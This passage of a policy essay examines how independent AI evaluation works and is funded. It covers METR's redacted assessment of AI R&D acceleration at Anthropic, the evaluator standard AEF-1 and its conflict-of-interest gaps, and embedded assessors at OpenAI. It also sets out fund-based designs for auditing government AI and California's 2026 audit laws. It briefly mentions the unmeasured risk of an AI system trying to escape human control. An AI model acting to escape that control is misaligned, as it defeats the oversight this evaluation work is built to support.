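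Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

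Such a notice protects readers, because they know they are taking much of the argument on trust. The public had no such warning when PwC stayed silent about its Robodebt report. But even with the notice, readers can't know how they would have interpreted the missing evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The forensic experiment suggests that this kind of open-ended judgment is the easiest for a client to influence.

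Before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raised a similar concern in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argued that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgments. On this view, redactions do some damage even when the assessor is honest, because other researchers can't find the assessor's mistakes.

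Access did allow METR to correct Anthropic's account. The company's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less certain and called a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two." Like the Home Office's mild summary of the face search results, Anthropic's wording was defensible, but in both cases an evaluator who had seen the numbers gave the public a clearer picture.

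METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organizations, has tried to define what independence requires. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so the evaluators wrote their own rules. Their December 2025 standard, AEF-1, covers access to the system, payment that depends on the findings, and when staff must step aside. It comes with a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

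The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) asks AI companies to use evaluators that they don't own or govern and that have no other significant business with them. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Companies should also bring in several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from choosing a lenient one.

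The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's members are too close to the industry to call themselves independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he describes how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if shareholders in oil companies funded the groups that assessed oil companies. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which he criticized in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

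Bak-Coleman first objects that the checklist leaves out recent jobs. He is right about the wording, which covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation, so someone who left the company last month can truthfully answer no. He points to a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was credited on a report evaluating it, although the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job. Section 2.4 of the standard does require evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest in general, which could include a recent job, but it lets them decide what counts. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

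The same question, about simultaneous employment, doesn't cover pending job offers. METR correctly answered "No" to it even though one member of its team at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company at the time. To its credit, METR disclosed the job talks anyway, and its list of disclosures is Bak-Coleman's source for them. But readers tend to make too little allowance for a disclosed conflict, and a rule requiring people in job talks to step aside would have protected the assessment better.

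Donors' investments are harder to deal with. Section 2.2 requires that the company under evaluation must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator." As worded, this applies only to the company itself, not to a donor who owns shares in it. The general duty to disclose conflicts might cover those shares, if the evaluator knew about them and thought them relevant. A foundation with a broad stock portfolio probably holds some AI shares, and listing every such holding would tell readers little. An evaluator could reasonably disclose major donors with large, direct stakes.

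Bak-Coleman notes that Section 2.2 also doesn't bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Another clause does require evaluators to disclose a competitor's equity stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

Future access may be the hardest problem, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't solve it. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody mentions it. The Forum's letter forbids rewards that depend on findings. An explicit promise of another invitation would probably break that rule, but an unspoken hope of one would not.

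The evaluators' own policies go further than the checklist in some respects. Transluce bars people from evaluating a developer if they, their spouse or a dependent have a significant financial interest in it. METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of its staff's conflicts would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks a reasonable outsider would trust it materially less, given the whole network of investors and charities.

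Evaluators also have a practical reason to hire people with industry ties. Few people understand how companies train frontier models, and many of them learned it by working at one of those companies. Banning everyone who has worked for a developer in the past four years could leave an evaluator without the expertise to notice a problem. This is a good argument against long bans, but not against disclosure, because a former employee can disclose a past job and still do the work.

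### What counts as "employee-like" access?

Transluce says its access to OpenAI "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team.

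OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable investigations, but that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

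Both sides may be right about different kinds of assessment. An assessor checking one claim about one training run may not need Slack access, but one looking for problems the company hasn't noticed or mentioned needs to hear from people management didn't select. Von Arx says employees "tell you what you're missing."

This is why the firing of three OpenAI safety researchers became part of the dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from 1 October that OpenAI dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

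In an open letter, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni denied mishandling sensitive information. They said OpenAI's communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work as they had before. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that it had investigated first, that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust," and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. After OpenAI announced the assessors in November, Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

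The public evidence doesn't settle who is right about the firings. A company can have good grounds to dismiss someone who leaks confidential material, and employees can sincerely disagree about what they were allowed to share. Either way, an assessor's work may suffer, because OpenAI staff who believe that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with an outside group will probably be more careful about what they tell the next one.

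### Has an evaluator changed a finding to please an AI company?

Evaluators' dependence on developers is well documented, much of it by the evaluators themselves, but there is no public evidence that it has led an evaluator to change a finding about a frontier model.

METR's record is some evidence that evaluators can be candid. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic didn't end the relationship, and by August METR's staff were working inside the company. In November they published their doubts about the early warning threshold.

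One evaluator's experience with one company doesn't show how the others behave. METR takes no company money, and it's well known enough that dropping it after a critical report would have embarrassed Anthropic. A smaller evaluator might not have that protection. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. It may well have been right, but nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded assessor tells a company that its most valuable model is too dangerous to use.

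The lack of a proven case is also weaker evidence than it would be in an older field. Embedded assessments have existed for only a few months, and any sign of pressure would probably be in private drafts and messages. Even complete records of drafts would not show that an evaluator had avoided asking for a sensitive file because the company seemed likely to refuse. Transluce's promised list of requests and refusals will help outsiders judge OpenAI's conduct, but it can include only what Transluce asked for.

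## How could evaluation of government AI be paid for and run?

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let outside assessors in, on terms they helped write. But a government can order its own agencies to submit to tests, and it can collect the money for those tests and decide who picks the evaluator.

A government could set up evaluation of its AI in four ways. It could create a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for AI. It could accredit private evaluators and create a board to oversee them, as the United States did for company auditors. It could pool money from agencies in a fund whose managers would assign an evaluator to each system. Or it could employ its own inspectors.

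| | Research center (FFRDC) | Accredited market | Pooled fund | Public inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | The sponsoring agency, for years at a time | The agency, from an approved list | The fund's managers | The law, by naming the inspectorate |
| Who pays | The sponsoring agency | The agency | Agencies, through a levy | Taxpayers, or the inspected bodies through compulsory fees |
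| Who sets the scope | The sponsor | The agency, above the board's minimum | The fund | The inspectorate, within its legal powers |
| Who publishes | Usually the sponsor | Usually the agency | The fund or the evaluator | The inspectorate |
| Who can dismiss the evaluator | The sponsor | The agency, or the board for misconduct | The fund | Whoever appoints its leaders |
| Likely failure | It avoids questioning the sponsor's plans | Agencies shop for lenient evaluators | Evaluators start trying to please the fund | Too few staff, and political pressure |
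| Main cost | A permanent staff | Evaluators' fees and a board | Evaluators' fees and a small office | Possibly hundreds of public employees |

A research center would suit secret work, because its staff could hold security clearances and study the same systems for years. It would also be expensive. The ten existing study and analysis centers spent an average of about $90 million each in fiscal 2024, though an AI center could start much smaller. The Defense Department would need Congress to lift the yearly ban on new centers, or it could give the work to a center it already has. A center would be more independent if its sponsor didn't use the systems the center tested. The Commerce Department, for example, could sponsor a center that tested the Department of Homeland Security's AI.

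An accredited market would be the easiest to start, because agencies already hire private evaluators. Accreditation would exclude incompetent firms and let the board punish dishonest ones, but an agency could still choose whichever accredited firm it expected to be most lenient.

A pooled fund would take the choice of evaluator away from the organization being assessed, much like the board that Congress considered for assigning credit raters. But the fund would then be the client that evaluators have to please. If its managers wanted to avoid conflict, they could keep assigning work to firms that never caused trouble.

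### What the nuclear regulator shows about fees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, and its resident inspectors work inside them. The companies that run the plants pay most of its cost through fees set by law. They pay for their own inspection, as the implant maker PIP did when it hired TÜV Rheinland, but they can't hire a different regulator, and they owe the fees whatever the inspectors find.

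A plant's owner pays the commission but doesn't decide whether it comes back, so a lenient report can't win the commission more work, however large the fee. Restaurants also help pay for health inspectors through their taxes, and few people think this makes the inspectors lenient.

Compulsory fees don't remove the other influences on inspectors. A resident inspector sees ordinary working days, which a visitor may not. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. But someone who works at a plant every day may come to sympathize with its staff. Raji and colleagues also cite a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which auditors were more lenient toward businesses they had inspected before.

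Assessors embedded in AI companies have drawn the same criticism. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards calling the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays find it harder to criticize people who have almost become friends. Yet Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. Moving inspectors to a new site every few years would be a reasonable compromise, although each newcomer would have to learn the site from scratch.

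Nuclear companies have long complained that the commission is slow and expensive, while some other critics think it is too close to the industry. Both could be right, because a company that can't choose its regulator can't leave a wasteful one and has good reason to lobby politicians instead.

Fees also don't protect the commission from those politicians. In 2025 President Trump ordered it to speed up licensing and dismissed one of its commissioners. Faster licensing could be good policy, since needless delay also does harm. But a commissioner who has seen a colleague dismissed may hesitate to delay a reactor that the president wants.

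An inspectorate for government AI would be more exposed to this kind of pressure, because it would examine agencies that a president or prime minister is responsible for, while most American nuclear plants are owned by power companies. An inspectorate that answered to the legislature, as GAO does, would be harder for the executive to control, though agencies could still withhold records from it.

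Finding enough inspectors would also be hard. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds. They would reserve public staff for the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private firms could review a developer's management and security and run tests that need only ordinary access. A government that followed this advice would need fewer inspectors of its own, but it would need a way to choose and pay the private firms.

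### How the AI proposals differ

The main proposals for outside AI audits differ on who chooses the evaluator, who pays, and whether audits are mandatory. Nearly all are about AI companies, so a government would have to adapt them for its own agencies.

Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 kinds of audit, mostly American, ten of which were done by outsiders. In six of those ten, including audits of company accounts and organic food, the audited business chose and paid a private auditor, who always needed some form of accreditation. In the other four, including nursing home inspections, the regulator chose and paid a public body to do the audit. None of the 13 had a regulator assigning private auditors, so a pooled fund would have little American precedent. The best evidence for such a fund is still the pollution experiment in Gujarat.

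Raji and colleagues nevertheless favor having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or using a central fund. They also want an oversight board, accreditation, and a register where the public or approved readers could consult summaries of audit reports. They prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licensing, because licensing tends to reduce the number of practitioners and has had mixed effects on quality.

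*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that private auditors do most of the work, supervised by an "auditor of auditors." Several governments could appoint this body's board members so that no single government controls it. The paper doesn't recommend a particular way of paying auditors because there is too little evidence, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the audited company. It also suggests that governments require audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defense.

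That requirement would give evaluators access, because a company that wanted the contract would have to grant it. But if the audit had to be favorable, the agency and the company would both want the system to pass. A government could avoid this by requiring a complete, published report instead and leaving the decision to buy with officials who would have to defend it.

Koivula and Tlaie give the most detailed plan for a fund. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $19 billion would owe $9.5 million, and one that spent $100 billion would owe $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie consider similar to what large listed companies pay their auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them among companies. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference.

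The plan depends on companies choosing to join. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, provide the initial funding. But in the Forum's own account of outside assessment, developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them. Some companies might contribute to a fund and still refuse to let it make those decisions. A government wouldn't need its agencies' consent, so the plan may work better for public agencies than for the companies it was written for.

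### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits on 9 September 2026. One of them, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognizing "independent verification organizations." These organizations may charge the party they assess reasonable market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The law doesn't require anyone to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard would count as evidence but wouldn't settle the case.

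The companion law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may check whether a system's controls comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, or retaliate against whistleblowers on their own staff. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the official summary of the final law mentions only the ban during the audit.

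SB 813 also became weaker in the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have had courts presume that a developer with a certified system had taken reasonable care. That would have rewarded companies for getting certified, but also made a lenient certifier very valuable to them. A later version would have created a state commission on AI standards. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, welcomed amendments on 24 August that removed the commission and the state's role in writing minimum standards.

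The alliance still opposed both bills, arguing that California was setting up its own system before national and international standards were finished, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the bills. A company that can choose and pay its auditor, or go without one, gives up little by supporting such laws, though OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

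Illinois has gone further with a July 2026 law that requires the major frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). MLex (2026) reported in September that federal legislation had stalled and that other states would probably follow California in 2027.

California's laws leave the evaluation of government AI largely unchanged. StateScoop reports that the state has launched an AI assistant that guides residents through its services and has given agencies access to Anthropic's Claude. A California agency can still decide whether to have such a system tested, and can still hire and pay the evaluator itself. But the register should make it easier to identify some of these evaluators, and people will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct to the state.

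### A design for one agency

Suppose an agency spends $200 million a year on AI. A law could take 1% of that spending, or $2 million, and pay it into a fund run by an audit office that answers to the legislature. The fund could spend the money like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ten evaluations at $160,000 each | $1,600,000 |
| Full back-checks of two of them, at the same price | $320,000 |
| Administration | $80,000 |
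| Total | $2,000,000 |

If a skilled evaluator costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, $160,000 pays for about 33 weeks of one person's work, or 11 weeks for a team of three. METR's assessment at Anthropic took slightly less work than that, so $160,000 is enough for a serious test. But it's well below what the Australian departments paid PwC and Deloitte, and a complicated system might need two or three times as much.

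The $80,000 for administration wouldn't pay for even one full-time specialist, so a fund for a single agency would be fragile. If ten agencies of this size shared a fund, it would have $800,000 for administration and could order 100 evaluations a year. Evaluators would then work on many agencies' systems, so a dispute with one agency would matter less to them.

The fund would choose which systems to test. If the agency ran 40, each would get a test every four years on average, so the riskiest should come first. Complaints would help identify them. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. But they also cite evidence that people in poorer neighborhoods report street problems less often, and a claimant who doesn't know a computer made the decision can't complain about the computer. To find problems that complaints miss,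 the fund could choose three of each year's ten systems at random and the other seven by risk and complaints.

The fund could instead spend the back-check money on repeating a random fifth of the tests in all ten evaluations, which would cost about the same as repeating two evaluations in full. If an evaluator had falsified one test, either method would have a 20% chance of catching it. If the evaluator had falsified five tests in the same evaluation, repeating a fifth of the tests would have about a 67% chance of catching at least one, while full repeats would still have a 20% chance. But full repeats are better at finding questions that the first evaluator never asked, and they avoid the cost of setting up access ten times, so a sensible fund would do some of each.

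An honest evaluator can get a different result from a back-check. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. The fund should therefore look for a pattern of differences that favor the agency. If an honest evaluator's mistakes were equally likely to go either way, five differences would all favor the agency only about 3% of the time.

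The evaluator's contract would need five terms:

- A third party, here the fund, assigns the evaluator and sets the scope. The office that runs the system can point out a conflict of interest but can't suggest a replacement.
- The fund pays a fixed fee for a complete report, whatever its conclusions.
- The evaluator can publish the report 60 days after delivering it. The agency can use that time to correct errors, fix security holes and write a reply.
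- The evaluator sends the full report to an auditor outside the agency on the day the agency receives it. The audit office that runs the fund could play this role.
- The assessed office has no say in whether the evaluator gets more work.

Under these terms, an outside body could have included the accuracy of income averaging in the scope of the Robodebt review, and PwC couldn't have collected its final payment without delivering the report. The Home Office would have had less control over when the report on face recognition was published. The National Physical Laboratory delivered its final version in April 2025 and could have published it in June instead of waiting until December.

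The agency would still control access to the system, because a fund can't hand over the agency's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. The same rule would help here, because an agency that withheld its error records would get a report stating that the evaluator couldn't rule out serious errors, which might be worse for the agency than releasing the records.

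An agency could also avoid the levy by relabeling its spending. Robodebt used no AI, so a levy on AI alone would not have covered it. A levy on all automated decision systems would be harder to avoid, although the fund would have more systems to cover. Some of the most harmful systems may be cheap, so the size of an agency's contribution shouldn't determine how much its systems are tested.

### Secrecy, scarce experts and a hostile minister

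Secrecy is a problem for the design because intelligence agencies, armed services and police forces sometimes have good reasons not to publish. The evaluator could send the full report to the outside auditor and a legislative committee, and publish a version that says what it leaves out and why. SB 813 has a modest version of this rule. A verification organization that removes secrets from its annual report to the state must describe and justify the removal, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the removed information for five years.

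Security clearances are a harder problem, because an agency that decides who gets one can control who evaluates it. When MIT tried to investigate the missile software review, it proposed investigators who had clearances, but the Missile Defense Agency still refused to give them the documents. The law would have to let the legislature's auditor approve a small group of cleared evaluators in advance and give them a right to the records. For the most secret systems, an existing research center might be the only organization with suitable staff. The fund could hire it, as long as the agency under review didn't sponsor the center.

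Even this could fail if the agency refused to cooperate, as several agencies did during GAO's audit of DOGE. The legislature could fund a system for the next year only if the evaluation report was finished, whether or not it was favorable.

Experts are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that specialized safety evaluators and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to work on frontier AI. The ten evaluations and two back-checks in the example would take about eight full-time evaluators, so 20 such agencies would need about 150. If every agency had to start at once, the queues could resemble those for European medical devices, and agencies would soon ask for exemptions.

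Evaluating most government systems doesn't require frontier specialists, though. A statistician who has never trained a language model can measure how often a benefits system wrongly accuses people. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests training academic researchers, who have many of the necessary skills and might welcome the income. A government could begin by evaluating AI used in policing, benefits and immigration, and add other uses as the number of evaluators grew.

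In a small field, the back-checker will often compete with the first evaluator, and might just as easily exaggerate its rival's mistakes to win work as overlook them. The fund could hide the first evaluator's name and results until the back-check was complete, though in a field of three firms the back-checker might guess who it was. Employing a few public inspectors to do some of the back-checks would also help.

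A hostile minister could try to replace the fund's director or cut its budget, even without the power to choose the evaluator, withhold the fee or stop publication. A levy set by law as a share of spending would protect the budget better than a yearly grant. The director could serve a single fixed term and be removable only by the legislature. If the minister's party controlled the legislature, it could change all these rules, but it would have to do so in public.

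The minister could also accept a critical report and do nothing. The design could require a written reply to each finding within the 60 days. The fund could also replace one of its ten evaluations each year with several short retests of systems that did badly. After police chiefs reversed the higher face recognition threshold, a retest at the setting the police were using would have shown that the bias had returned.
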